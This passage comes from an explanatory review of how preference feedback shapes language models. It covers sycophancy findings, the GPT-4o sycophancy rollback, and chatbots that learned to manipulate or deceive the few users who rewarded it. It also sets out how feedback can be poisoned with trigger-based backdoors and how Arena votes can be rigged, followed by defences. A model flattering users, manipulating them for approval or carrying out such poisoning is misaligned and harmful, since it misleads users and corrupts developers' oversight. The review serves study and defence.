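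Most importantly, the median ignores how strongly people feel. This stops Ann from exaggerating, but it also stops people with a real and urgent need from making it count. In the example with 60% who slightly prefer A and 40% who strongly prefer B, the median preference is 0.2 in favour of A, so the method chooses A although B is worth more on average. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that the loss from using the median shrinks as raters are added, because the median approaches the average. But in a lopsided population like this one, the median does not approach the average, however many raters take part.

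### One model, several models or a model for each person

A single model trained on pooled data can learn from everybody and give everyone the same facts. PRISM participants largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They gave an average rating of 54 to the importance of a model reflecting their own values, and those ratings varied widely. One person's preferences can also help predict a stranger's. In *PEBS* (2026), a reward model trained on pooled PRISM data correctly predicted 64% of the choices made by people outside its training data.

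The objection to using one model for everyone is that many people get something they would not have chosen. In PRISM's US sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the four or fewer on offer. A developer could keep one model and reward only what opposing groups both approve of, but that would not give either group its first choice.

Separate models for different populations can fit local values more closely. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to turn answers from national value surveys into artificial comparisons for 20 countries, then trained separate models for five of them. This reduced the distance between a model and its country's measured cultural profile by up to 27.7% compared with strong alternatives. People in India, Brazil and Japan also judged the resulting answers more typical of their country's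 values. However, these judgments did not measure which answers people preferred, and the researchers had picked the prompts on which the models differed most. *PALMs* (2026) also trains one model per country, using Community Alignment data.

But much of the disagreement that a national model is supposed to resolve is between people in the same country. Zhang and colleagues found wide variation in values within all five countries they surveyed. A religious minority might do worse under a national model than under a global one, if people elsewhere share its views. Dividing users by age or religion instead would still leave disagreement within each group, and every division leaves less data for each model.

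Personalisation fits answers to each user. This removes most of the reason to exaggerate, because a user's feedback no longer has to outweigh anyone else's. But the median rater made only 19 comparisons in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment, far too few to train a separate reward model for each person. *PEBS* instead adjusts a shared reward model's scores for each rater, and stays closer to the group's pattern when it has little data on that rater.

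A more serious objection is that people may reward answers that harm them or others. Kirk and colleagues give the example of participants who want models to seem more human despite evidence of harm. Someone convinced that antibiotics cure colds could likewise train a personal model to agree. Personalisation is therefore easier to defend for things like tone and length, where the user is the best judge of what they want, than for factual questions, which have the same answer for every user.

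## How do errors that people share become errors of the model?

Honest disagreement among raters is visible in the data because they choose different answers. But when most raters make the same mistake, their agreement makes the comparisons look more reliable than they are. The most studied shared mistake is rewarding a model for agreeing with a user who is wrong.

### Do people reward agreement?

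*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence from Anthropic's comparisons of helpful answers. It used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of answers by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, and estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Together the features predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out comparisons, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, though not always the best. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

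The team also asked crowdworkers to choose, for each of 266 misconceptions, between an answer that explained why the user was wrong and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. They usually picked the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. They could not look anything up, and they were not the people who held the belief, so the result is better evidence of how hard it is to check a persuasive answer than of how much people like to hear that they are right.

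A model should agree with a user who is right, so agreement is not always a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI grader to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer endorsed it. The grader matched human labels about 92% of the time. The table shows the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

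| Type of claim | Anthropic's early data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In 40 to 70% of comparisons, both answers agreed with the user equally. The preference for agreement was modest overall, and a developer would want it on valid factual claims. The Chatbot Arena figure of 23.4 is worrying because voters there often preferred agreement with moral or personal claims that deserved a challenge. Raters for Community Alignment slightly preferred less agreement on such claims. The three datasets differ in their raters, instructions and models, so the study can't show which of these differences explains the results.

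Personal advice has attracted the most concern. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), which *Science* published in 2026. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), the models endorsed users 49% more often than people did on general advice questions and Reddit posts. In 2,000 of the posts, Reddit readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, but the models found the writer not at fault in 51% of these.

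Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with about 800 people each. In one, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read AI advice that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the other, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. Hidden instructions told the model to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

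In both experiments, people whom the model agreed with rated the quality of its responses 9% higher, or about half a point on a seven-point scale. They trusted the model 6 to 9% more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They described the flattering model as objective about as often as the non-flattering one. They also became more convinced that they had been right, so flattery may change people's beliefs as well as their ratings.

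Each participant used only one version of the model, so these ratings resemble a thumbs up or down more than a comparison. The live experiment also had no neutral adviser. The less agreeable model was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so people may have rated it lower for being harsh as well as for disagreeing, and they might have rated a tactful correction higher.

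### How training amplifies a small preference

Half a point would matter little if a trained model simply matched people's preferences, but training can turn a small lead in reward into a large change in behaviour. Shapira and colleagues prove exactly when this happens. For any prompt and any behaviour, ideal RLHF changes how often the model shows that behaviour by

change in rate = covariance of the behaviour with exp(β × reward) ÷ average of exp(β × reward)

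The covariance and the average are both calculated over the starting model's answers, and the exponential is the weight that training gives each answer. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, so a behaviour becomes more common exactly when the starting model's answers that show it have a higher average weight than its other answers.

Suppose a user is sure that antibiotics cure colds, and the starting model endorses this 30% of the time. Endorsing it earns 0.3 more reward than correcting it, and β is 5. If a correction has a reward of 0, its weight is 1, and an endorsement's weight is exp(5 × 0.3), or 4.48. The average weight is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4.48 = 2.04. For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the covariance is the rate, times one minus the rate, times the difference in average weight:

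0.3 × 0.7 × (4.48 − 1) = 0.73

Dividing 0.73 by 2.04 gives a rise of 0.36, so the trained model endorses the false belief about 66% of the time.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 0.3 requires only 57% of raters to prefer the endorsement. The trained model endorses the belief more often than the raters did, and with β at 10 the rate would reach 90%. Training changes a model little if it is already nearly certain of a fact. If the starting model endorsed the belief only 1% of the time, the same training with β at 5 would raise the rate to just 4.3%.

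Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured preferences of about this size. Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer in about 59% of comparisons in Anthropic's data and in Chatbot Arena, a lead of about 0.36. In Community Alignment the share was 52%, a lead of 0.1. These figures include valid claims, and agreeable answers may have won for other reasons, so they don't predict how much any model would change. But they show that a preference can look weak in the data and still matter after strong training.

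Training can also make a model endorse an error more often even when endorsements earn less reward on average than corrections. Suppose corrections always earn 0, while nine in ten endorsements earn −0.4 and the tenth, which is unusually charming, earns 1.6. Endorsements then earn −0.2 on average. Weak training, with β at 0.5, lowers the rate of endorsement from 30% to 29%. Stronger training, with β at 5, raises it to 99% because it heavily favors the few charming answers. A developer who tested only a lightly trained model would miss the increase.

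Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed the model's first answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the endorsements scored higher on average. They then had a different model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As predicted, choosing from more answers made endorsement more common on the prompts where endorsements had scored higher and less common on the others.

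On most prompts, then, the reward favoured correction. This may help explain why Sharma and colleagues got mixed results with the reward model behind Claude 2. Using it to pick the best of up to 32 answers made a model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to praise an argument because the user liked it. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed too.

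### Why more comparisons do not help

More data only makes the estimate of a systematic bias, such as the preference for agreement, more precise. If 57% of raters prefer the endorsement of a false claim to its correction, 100 comparisons might favour the correction by chance, but a million make it virtually certain that the reward model will favour the endorsement. The bias remains in Shapira and colleagues' analysis, which assumes unlimited data.

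The choice of comparisons matters more than their number, because a few pairs in which raters firmly reject flattery can outweigh many in which they mildly favour it. When β is small and the reward model can fit people's choices exactly, whether endorsement becomes more or less common depends on its average log-odds (the logarithm of its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing). Suppose endorsement wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the flattery is absurd. It wins 54% of all choices, yet the average log-odds is about −0.09, so weak training makes endorsement slightly less common.

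A model might learn flattery even from raters who make no mistakes. If most users in the data are right, raters will usually be right to prefer agreement, and the reward model may learn that agreement is good in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raised this possibility but did not train a model on the human comparisons to test it. They suggest reweighting the data so that cases where the user should be corrected have enough influence.

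Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person shares the misconception. Chatbot Arena's high figure for invalid moral claims fits the conjecture, since its voters ask their own questions. But overall, its voters preferred agreement no more strongly than the crowdworkers in Anthropic's data, who judged answers as if they had written the requests.

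Replacing raters with an AI judge can also introduce a shared error, because one judge applies the same rules to every answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 attractive values, such as supportiveness and empathy, because a judge was likely to confuse them with agreement, and then had Claude Opus write grading rules for them. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

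The researchers then trained a small Llama model with each set of rules, and with rules that favoured the opposite of each value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for the models trained to show the opposite. The gap had been 0.3 points after 10 steps. Rules for 20 randomly chosen values increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others, so the experiment does not show that AI judges usually encourage flattery.

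### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose leaving the human comparisons as they are and subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing endorsement is

penalty = (1/β) × log(average weight of endorsements ÷ average weight of corrections)

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. In the antibiotics example, this is log(4.48) ÷ 5, or 0.3, which exactly cancels the extra reward for agreeing. With the rare charming answers, the penalty has to be 1.14, even though endorsements earned less than corrections on average.

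In both examples the trained model would endorse the false belief 30% of the time, as it did before training. The researchers prove that this model's policy is the closest to the one ordinary training would produce, among all policies that endorse the belief no more often than the starting model. It should therefore keep most of what the training taught about other qualities, such as clarity, but they have not measured whether it does.

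The penalty prevents amplification but does not correct the starting model's errors. It also requires the developer to know that the user's belief is false and to detect whether an answer endorses it. An answer can endorse a belief without saying so, for example by giving only the evidence in its favour. Any automatic detector will miss some of these answers, and a strongly optimized policy can learn to write more of them.

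Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would also take too much computation, so the researchers suggest a single penalty that holds the average rate steady. They did not try it in training. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward before choosing the best of several answers.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of sycophancy in a released product is an update of GPT-4o that OpenAI finished rolling out to ChatGPT users on 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

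Before its release, the model generally scored well on fixed sets of test prompts, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they did not specifically report sycophancy, and no release test measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the positive results and released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

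The trial with users was poorly suited to catching the problem because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers and how much people used the model, and flattery can improve all of these. Participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated flattering advice more highly and did not consider it less objective. If the people who test a model share the bias of the people whose feedback trained it, a more biased model will look better.

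By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It also changed its release rules so that problems with behaviour, including deception and personality, can now block a release even when user trials look good. The company said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, try some updates on volunteers first and explain the known limitations of even small updates.

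The case does not prove that thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback caused the sycophancy, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It reported no results that separate their effects. Meta's live test of Love reactions is clearer evidence about feedback buttons in general, because it varied only the weight on one reward.

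Some invented numbers show how changing the balance between two rewards, but not the rewards themselves, can change which behaviour training favours. Suppose the main reward favours correction by 0.2, while thumbs favour agreement by 0.6. If thumbs make up 10% of the total reward, correction leads by 0.12, and training with β at 5 lowers the rate of agreement from 30% to 19%. If thumbs make up 30%, agreement leads by 0.04, and the same training raises the rate from 30% to 34%.

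OpenAI also saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested something similar by giving 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before a question. This raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The users and profiles were artificial, so the effect in real products could be smaller or larger.

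### When only a few users reward manipulation

The GPT-4o update changed how the model treated users in general, but a model can also learn to mislead only the people who reward it for doing so. Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (ICLR 2025) by training chatbots on feedback from simulated users in settings such as therapy-style conversations and help with bookings.

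The chatbots reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users to get better feedback. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbots learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with everyone else.

Shapira and colleagues' theorem helps explain how such a small group can have this effect. It applies to each prompt separately, and the prompt includes everything the user has written so far. If a user's messages reveal that they will reward manipulation, training can make manipulation more common in conversations like theirs without changing the others. The problem would then appear in at most 2% of conversations with randomly chosen users, so a small test could easily miss it.

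The researchers tried to prevent this by having an AI judge veto harmful conversations before the chatbot trained on them, and by mixing in ordinary safety training. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, and sometimes the chatbot learned subtler manipulation instead. If the judge misses some of the manipulation and users reward it, the chatbot still learns from it.

The researchers decided how the simulated users would respond, so the experiment does not show how many real people would reward manipulation. Real evaluators sometimes approve answers that mislead them, as in Wen and colleagues' disputed experiments with people who had little time. The 2% figure suggests that a model can learn to exploit susceptible users even when they are uncommon.

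### Raters under the same strain

People may also share errors because they work under the same conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, 2026) suggest that raters under sustained stress might start to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional comfort. This preference differs from sycophancy because an answer can comfort users without endorsing their beliefs. It also differs from a lasting taste because the same rater might choose differently after a rest.

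The argument uses illustrative numbers. If 20% of judgements come from raters under strain, and strain makes those raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, that answer's overall share rises by 3 percentage points. A rise from 50% to 53% puts its reward about 0.12 above the alternative's. With β at 5, a policy that originally gave the comforting answer half the time would give it 65% of the time.

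Checking whether raters agree would not reveal this bias if they all work under the same pressures. Similar conditions also make a large workforce less informative than its size suggests. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between judgements within a group is 0.1, their judgements are only about as informative as those of 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the average bias harder to measure accurately, but not larger. Nobody has measured such correlations among the people who compare AI answers.

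Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report no data on raters. The evidence that the work causes psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and labelling harmful material, and they acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about people who compare answers. Two of their five predictions are that raters' preference for unconditional comfort will grow the longer they are exposed to distressing material, and that affected models will respond with unusual comfort to prompts about grief or loneliness but not to neutral questions.

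They also plan a pilot study of three training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an open model, using 200 prompts. The pilot would test whether their measures of comforting language are reliable and distinguish distressing prompts from neutral ones. It could not show that strained raters caused any difference, particularly because GPT-4o rated preferences in the new comparisons used to train the model. A direct test would need either records of what individual raters had seen and how their choices changed over time, or an experiment that varied their working conditions. AI companies do not normally publish these records.

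## Can a few hostile users change a model for everyone?

A few hostile users can change a small model in the laboratory. Two hundred manipulated examples were enough to make one model accept an invented fact in many multiple-choice questions, though it mostly ignored that fact when researchers asked open questions. It is unknown whether this has happened to a deployed chatbot, and the studies of such attacks report no confirmed case.

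Unlike raters who share an honest bias, a hostile user can concentrate on one subject. Researchers call the resulting training data poisoned.

Honest judgements give some protection. Suppose 73% of honest raters prefer Answer A to Answer B, and every hostile rater picks B. Hostile raters must supply almost 32% of all judgements before B takes the lead, because honest raters then supply about 68.5%, and 73% of that is half the total. If honest raters split 52% to 48% in favour of A, hostile raters need only about 4%. On a subject that only hostile users ask about, such as an invented animal or a small company, there may be no honest judgements to counter theirs.

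### What an attacker can control

A paid rater usually controls only the ratings. They can rate the worse of two answers higher, but someone else chose the prompt and a model wrote the answers.

An ordinary chatbot user writes prompts as well as giving feedback, so they can return to the same subject many times and supply most of the feedback on it. But the model writes the answers, so the user can't reward a claim the model never makes.

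Someone who can edit the stored training data, such as an employee, an intruder or a contributor to a public dataset, controls the prompts, the answers and the labels. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) point out in *PoisonBench* that developers who get their comparisons from hired annotators or other companies' models usually can't trace how each comparison was made.

Control over scores can also matter when a model's weights never change. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) studied software that rewrites a chatbot's standing instructions to raise the chatbot's scores. When they replaced the helpfulness score with one that rewarded harm, the peak rate of harmful answers rose by 48 percentage points. Harmful requests alone changed that rate by −2 to +18 points, depending on which honest score the software used.

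### Tay and BlenderBot 3

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that imitated a teenager and was designed to learn from its conversations. Microsoft withdrew it within a day, after users had got it to post racist and sexist messages, and blamed a coordinated attack. Some of the worst posts only repeated what users had told Tay to repeat, and Microsoft did not publish a detailed account of how the learning worked. Hostile users clearly controlled some of what Tay posted, but it is uncertain how far they changed its answers to other people.

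Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to the American public in August 2022. Users could rate its messages and explain what was wrong with the bad ones, and Meta collected conversations from users who consented, to train later versions. Within days the model repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories and false claims about the 2020 election. Hostile ratings can't explain this, because the model did not retrain itself during conversations and Meta had not yet trained it on the ratings.

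Neither episode is a confirmed case of hostile ratings changing a model's weights. The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none has occurred, because a hostile thumbs up looks like any other in a log and companies publish little about the feedback they train on. The GPT-4o update suggests that user ratings can change a deployed chatbot's behavior, but nobody has reported that those ratings were insincere.

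### One user and two hundred examples

Hilel and colleagues tested what an attacker could do with an ordinary user's access, using a simulation rather than a live product. They built a dataset of 2,000 examples to imitate the feedback a company might collect, with 10% from the attacker and the rest from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They then used KTO to train Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on this data.

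In the main test, the attacker tried to make the model treat a made-up animal as real. The researchers then asked the model to choose between a statement about the animal and a statement that the species does not exist.

| Attacker's access | Model chose the invented fact |
|---|---|
| No attack | 5% |
| Prompts and ratings, weaker attack | 51% |
| Prompts and ratings, stronger attack | 65% |
| Stored training data | 97% |

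The attacks barely changed the model's general ability. In the attack with data access, its score on TinyMMLU, a short test of knowledge in many subjects, went from 63.2% to 62.9%. In the attack using only prompts and ratings, it stayed at around 60%. A developer who ran only a test like this before releasing an update would not notice either attack.

But the test had two options, so a model that guessed would pick the invented fact half the time. The weaker attack therefore removed the model's preference for the right answer without creating a clear preference for the wrong one. The stronger attack, at 65%, created a modest preference for the invented fact.

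The same method worked on false financial news, raising the rate of choosing the false headline to 81%. The effect is smaller than that figure suggests because the untrained model already chose the false headline 34% of the time. It had no information about the latest news, and a false headline about a well-known company or index is plausible.

### Does ordinary feedback dilute an attack?

A company might expect a few hostile examples to disappear among thousands of honest ones. Hilel and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. With 1,000 poisoned examples, the false news succeeded 85% of the time among 2,000 ordinary examples and 73% among 10,000. (The workshop version of the study describes the larger mixture as one poisoned example to 100 ordinary ones. That would mean only 100 poisoned examples, and a stronger result.)

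The proposed explanation is that the poisoned examples all push the model towards the same answer, while ordinary feedback is about other things. A thousand ratings of recipes and essays don't push the model away from a false headline, so they don't cancel the ratings that push it towards one.

The attack succeeded less often when there was more ordinary data, so the number of poisoned examples is not all that matters, and a company with more users may be safer. But even 10,000 examples is far fewer than the million used to train Meta's Love reward model. Two hundred poisoned examples would be 0.02% of that million, and these experiments don't show whether the attack would still work at that proportion.

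The ordinary examples may also have done unusually little to counteract the attack. Zephyr's developers had already trained it on UltraFeedback, so it had little left to learn from these examples. New feedback would have changed the model more, and might have interfered with what it was learning from the attacker.

### From choosing a falsehood to stating it

People rarely ask a chatbot to choose between two prepared statements, and when the researchers asked open questions instead, the attack on facts mostly failed. With datasets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, 10 to 40% of them poisoned, the model reverted to its earlier knowledge. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it stated the falsehood 16% of the time, but no ordinary user would supply half of a company's feedback.

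An attacker who could edit the training data did much better, getting the falsehood into 93% of open-ended answers. Fine-tuning on feedback can evidently teach a model new facts, but an attacker limited to prompts and ratings struggles to make the model state them unprompted.

Insecure code was an exception. With 200 poisoned examples among 2,000, the model wrote code with a particular security fault in 60% of open programming tasks. Hilel and colleagues suggest that this is easier because the model can already produce the insecure pattern and training only has to make it more likely, whereas an invented animal contradicts what the model has learned. If they are right, hostile ratings are a greater threat to a model's habits than to its factual accuracy. A missing security check may also be harder to notice than an imaginary animal, because the program still runs.

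The attack may work under different training methods, but the size of its effect varies between them. Hilel and colleagues conclude that it does not depend on a particular method, because it works under both KTO and DPO. But for the invented fact, they report a figure of only 11% in the multiple-choice test with DPO, compared with 51 to 65% with KTO. In open answers, the DPO figure was 5%.

The experiments also left out the filters and checks that a company might apply before training. The main attack used 200 examples, which is exactly the number of prompts InstructGPT allowed per account, and an attacker could open more accounts. Hilel and colleagues informed major AI companies of their results, but it is unknown how well these companies' private safeguards would have worked.

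### Are larger models harder to poison?

Fu and colleagues tested 21 open models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, against an attacker who could edit stored comparisons. In one attack, the attacker wanted the model to mention a chosen name, such as a car company or a politician, whenever a certain phrase, called a trigger, appeared in the prompt. The researchers altered 3% of Anthropic's early comparisons, or thousands of examples, and trained each model with DPO.

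The measure of success was the rise in the share of answers that mentioned the name, compared with a model trained on clean data. Averaged over four names, the rise ranged from 0.7 percentage points for one model to 81.9 for another, and larger models were not reliably more resistant.

| Model family | Smallest model tested | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 8.0 points (0.5 billion) | 78.3 points (14 billion) |
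| OLMo | 9.7 points (1 billion) | 15.0 points (7 billion) |
| Gemma-2 | 10.6 points (2 billion) | 8.9 points (9 billion) |
| Yi-1.5 | 2.3 points (6 billion) | 0.7 points (9 billion) |
| Llama-2 | 66.9 points (7 billion) | 12.0 points (13 billion) |

The results also varied between names. After the attack, the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 mentioned Tesla only 4 percentage points more often, but Trump 96 points more often. A developer who tested only one name could easily conclude that a vulnerable model was safe. Even the largest of these models is small by current standards, so the comparison is weak evidence about the leading chatbots.

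Without the trigger, most of the poisoned models mentioned the names about as often as clean ones, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the attack. With the trigger, the poisoned models' answers sometimes also became less helpful. An AI judge found the clean version of one Qwen model more helpful than the dataset's own answers 58% of the time. For the poisoned versions, this fell to between 26% and 51%.

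In a second attack, Fu and colleagues tried to make the models worse in one respect at a time by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in 5% of UltraFeedback and again adding a trigger. Depending on the model, helpfulness fell by 21 to 58%, but truthfulness fell by only 2 to 20% and honesty by at most 12%. These scores came from a reward model, which can be unreliable at judging truth, so the smaller falls may partly reflect errors it did not detect.

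Searching for the exact trigger used in training would not be enough to catch the attack, because similar inputs can also set it off. In another test, the poisoned examples carried the dates 2024 and 2025, while the clean ones carried 2022 and 2023. Llama-3-8B scored about 63 for helpfulness with the earlier dates and 27 with the later ones. It also scored 28 with 2026 and 32 with 2027, which appeared in no training example, so it had learned something like "from 2024 onwards" as the trigger.

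Fu and colleagues also varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.01% to 5%. The logarithm of how often the model used the chosen name rose roughly in a straight line with this share, so each extra percentage point multiplied the frequency by about the same factor. This does not show whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters more, because the two rise together in a dataset of fixed size.

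An attacker with this much access can do things that no chatbot user can, such as rewriting the preferred answer to include a name. PoisonBench is therefore better evidence about tampered datasets than about hostile users.

### How many votes move a ranking?

Arena, the site where visitors vote between two anonymous chatbots, is a more public target for hostile users. A high rank is good advertising, and anyone can vote.

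The site uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn votes into a score for each chatbot. It fits all the scores together, so a vote between two chatbots also affects the others they have been compared with. An attacker can therefore raise a favourite's rank by voting on its competitors. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) traces this weakness to the Borda count, the rule that Bradley-Terry scores implicitly follow.

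The attacker must also know which chatbots wrote the two answers, but keeping the chatbots anonymous offers little protection. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that a simple classifier could recognise most of 22 models from their answers with over 95% accuracy. The researchers also simulated an attack on a copy of the ranking built from about 1.7 million past votes. Moving a model in the top five by one place took between 163 and 3,125 votes, and raising the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes.

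The attacker in that simulation needed many more conversations than votes, because it voted only when the target model appeared, and the site was choosing among well over a hundred models. Moving from fifth to first took about 206,000 conversations. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker who used every vote, including votes on other models, needed far fewer. With 20,000 rigged votes, this attacker raised its target models by about 10 places on average, compared with 4 for an attacker who voted only on the target. The paper also reports that hundreds of votes could be enough to improve a model's rank.

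When Min and colleagues added 100,000 honest votes to the simulation, the gain shrank by only about one place on average. The attack also worked when the target never appeared in the new contests, with gains of 5 or 6 places. It weakened more when the attacker couldn't recognise the models. As the share of contests where this happened rose from 10 to 50%, the gain fell from 8 places to between 4 and 6.

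Later work lowered the estimated effort again. In *InterPol* (2026), moving a model from fifth place to first took 45,800 simulated interactions when the attacker only supported that model, and 22,200 when the attacker also voted against the models ranked above it.

Fleisig and colleagues used a smaller set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. Rigging less than 2% of the votes was enough to raise a model two or three places, and the largest rise was 20 places, with up to 10,000 rigged votes. A ranking with millions of votes would take more rigged votes to change. They also found that an attacker can vote sincerely and still raise a favourite's rank, by as much as 15 to 20 places, by asking only about subjects on which it does well. Adding copies of other models that lose to the favourite but beat its rivals raised some models by up to 15 places. Together, the three kinds of manipulation raised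 one model by 45 places.

A few votes can decide a close contest between models. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) showed that removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed which model came first. The two leading models were both versions of GPT-4. The researchers searched for the most influential votes after the fact, which no voter could do, so the result shows that a narrow lead is fragile, but not that it is easy to attack. In another dataset, they had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes to change the leader.

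All these attacks were simulations run on copies of the data. Chatbot Arena's operators said in early 2025 that they knew of no attempt to manipulate the live ranking. They already limited how fast people could vote and looked for bots, and were adding further protections with the researchers' help, so the simulations probably make an attack on the live site look easier than it would have been. But the operators could only report attempts they had noticed, and Min and colleagues found that some of their own methods were hard to detect.

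### From a ranking to a model

A rigged ranking misleads people who are choosing a chatbot. To change the chatbot itself, the votes must reach its developer.

A few hostile users can change a model directly through their conversations and votes. When Arena tests an unreleased model, it shares the conversations with the company that made it to help improve the model, according to its policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. Public votes have also been used to train reward models, including the general one that Wen and colleagues used in their experiment on misleading answers.

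Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, estimated how much of this data the largest companies received. From the share of contests that included each company's models, they put OpenAI's share of the data at 20.4% and Google's at 19.2%. They also found that raising the proportion of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the site.

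LMArena disputed this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge and no human votes, so a gain there need not mean a higher place in the public ranking. That is a fair criticism of the claim about rankings, but the experiment still shows that training on data from the site can change how a model performs. However, Singh and colleagues used ordinary Arena data, so they did not measure what hostile votes would do.

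Votes can also affect users without entering the training data. A company may test several versions of a model in private and release the one that voters like best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. LMArena defended private testing by saying that it helps companies find their best models, so the votes can help decide which model everyone else receives. A private test may end after as few as 1,000 votes, so a small group could have more influence there than on the main ranking. Outsiders would struggle to recognise an unreleased model, but the company that made it could recognise it easily.

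The studies of vote rigging measured only its effect on the ranking. None trained a chatbot on the rigged votes, so no one has measured how many hostile voters it would take to change a model's answers this way.

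## Which defences work against manipulated feedback?

No known defence reliably stops manipulated feedback, but several make it harder to give or limit the damage. Developers can apply these defences when they collect ratings, combine them, train on them or release the updated model. Each can also discard honest feedback, because people with unusual but sincere views often look like attackers in the data.

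### Limiting what one account can do

Suppose a company has 2,250 ratings. Honest users gave 2,000 of them, at most five each, and one hostile account gave the other 250, or 11%. If the company counts at most five ratings per account, the hostile share falls to 5 in 2,005, or 0.25%. But an attacker who opens fifty accounts and gives five ratings from each will still have all 250 counted.

A cap therefore works only as well as the checks on new accounts. The company can ask for a phone number or a payment card, so that every extra account costs something. It can also look for duplicates, such as accounts that share a device or send nearly identical complaints within minutes of each other. These checks do little against fifty real people who agree to give the same false feedback.

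Checks for coordinated feedback can also flag real people who are right. For example, a patient with a rare disease might notice a chatbot recommending an outdated dose of a medicine and post about it in a forum. If fifty members opened accounts that evening and gave the answer a thumbs down, the company would see new accounts, a single subject and similar wording, just as it would in an attack. A cap on feedback per user discards most of the feedback from people who use the chatbot all day and know its faults best, and identity checks may drive away people who want to ask about illness or abuse anonymously.

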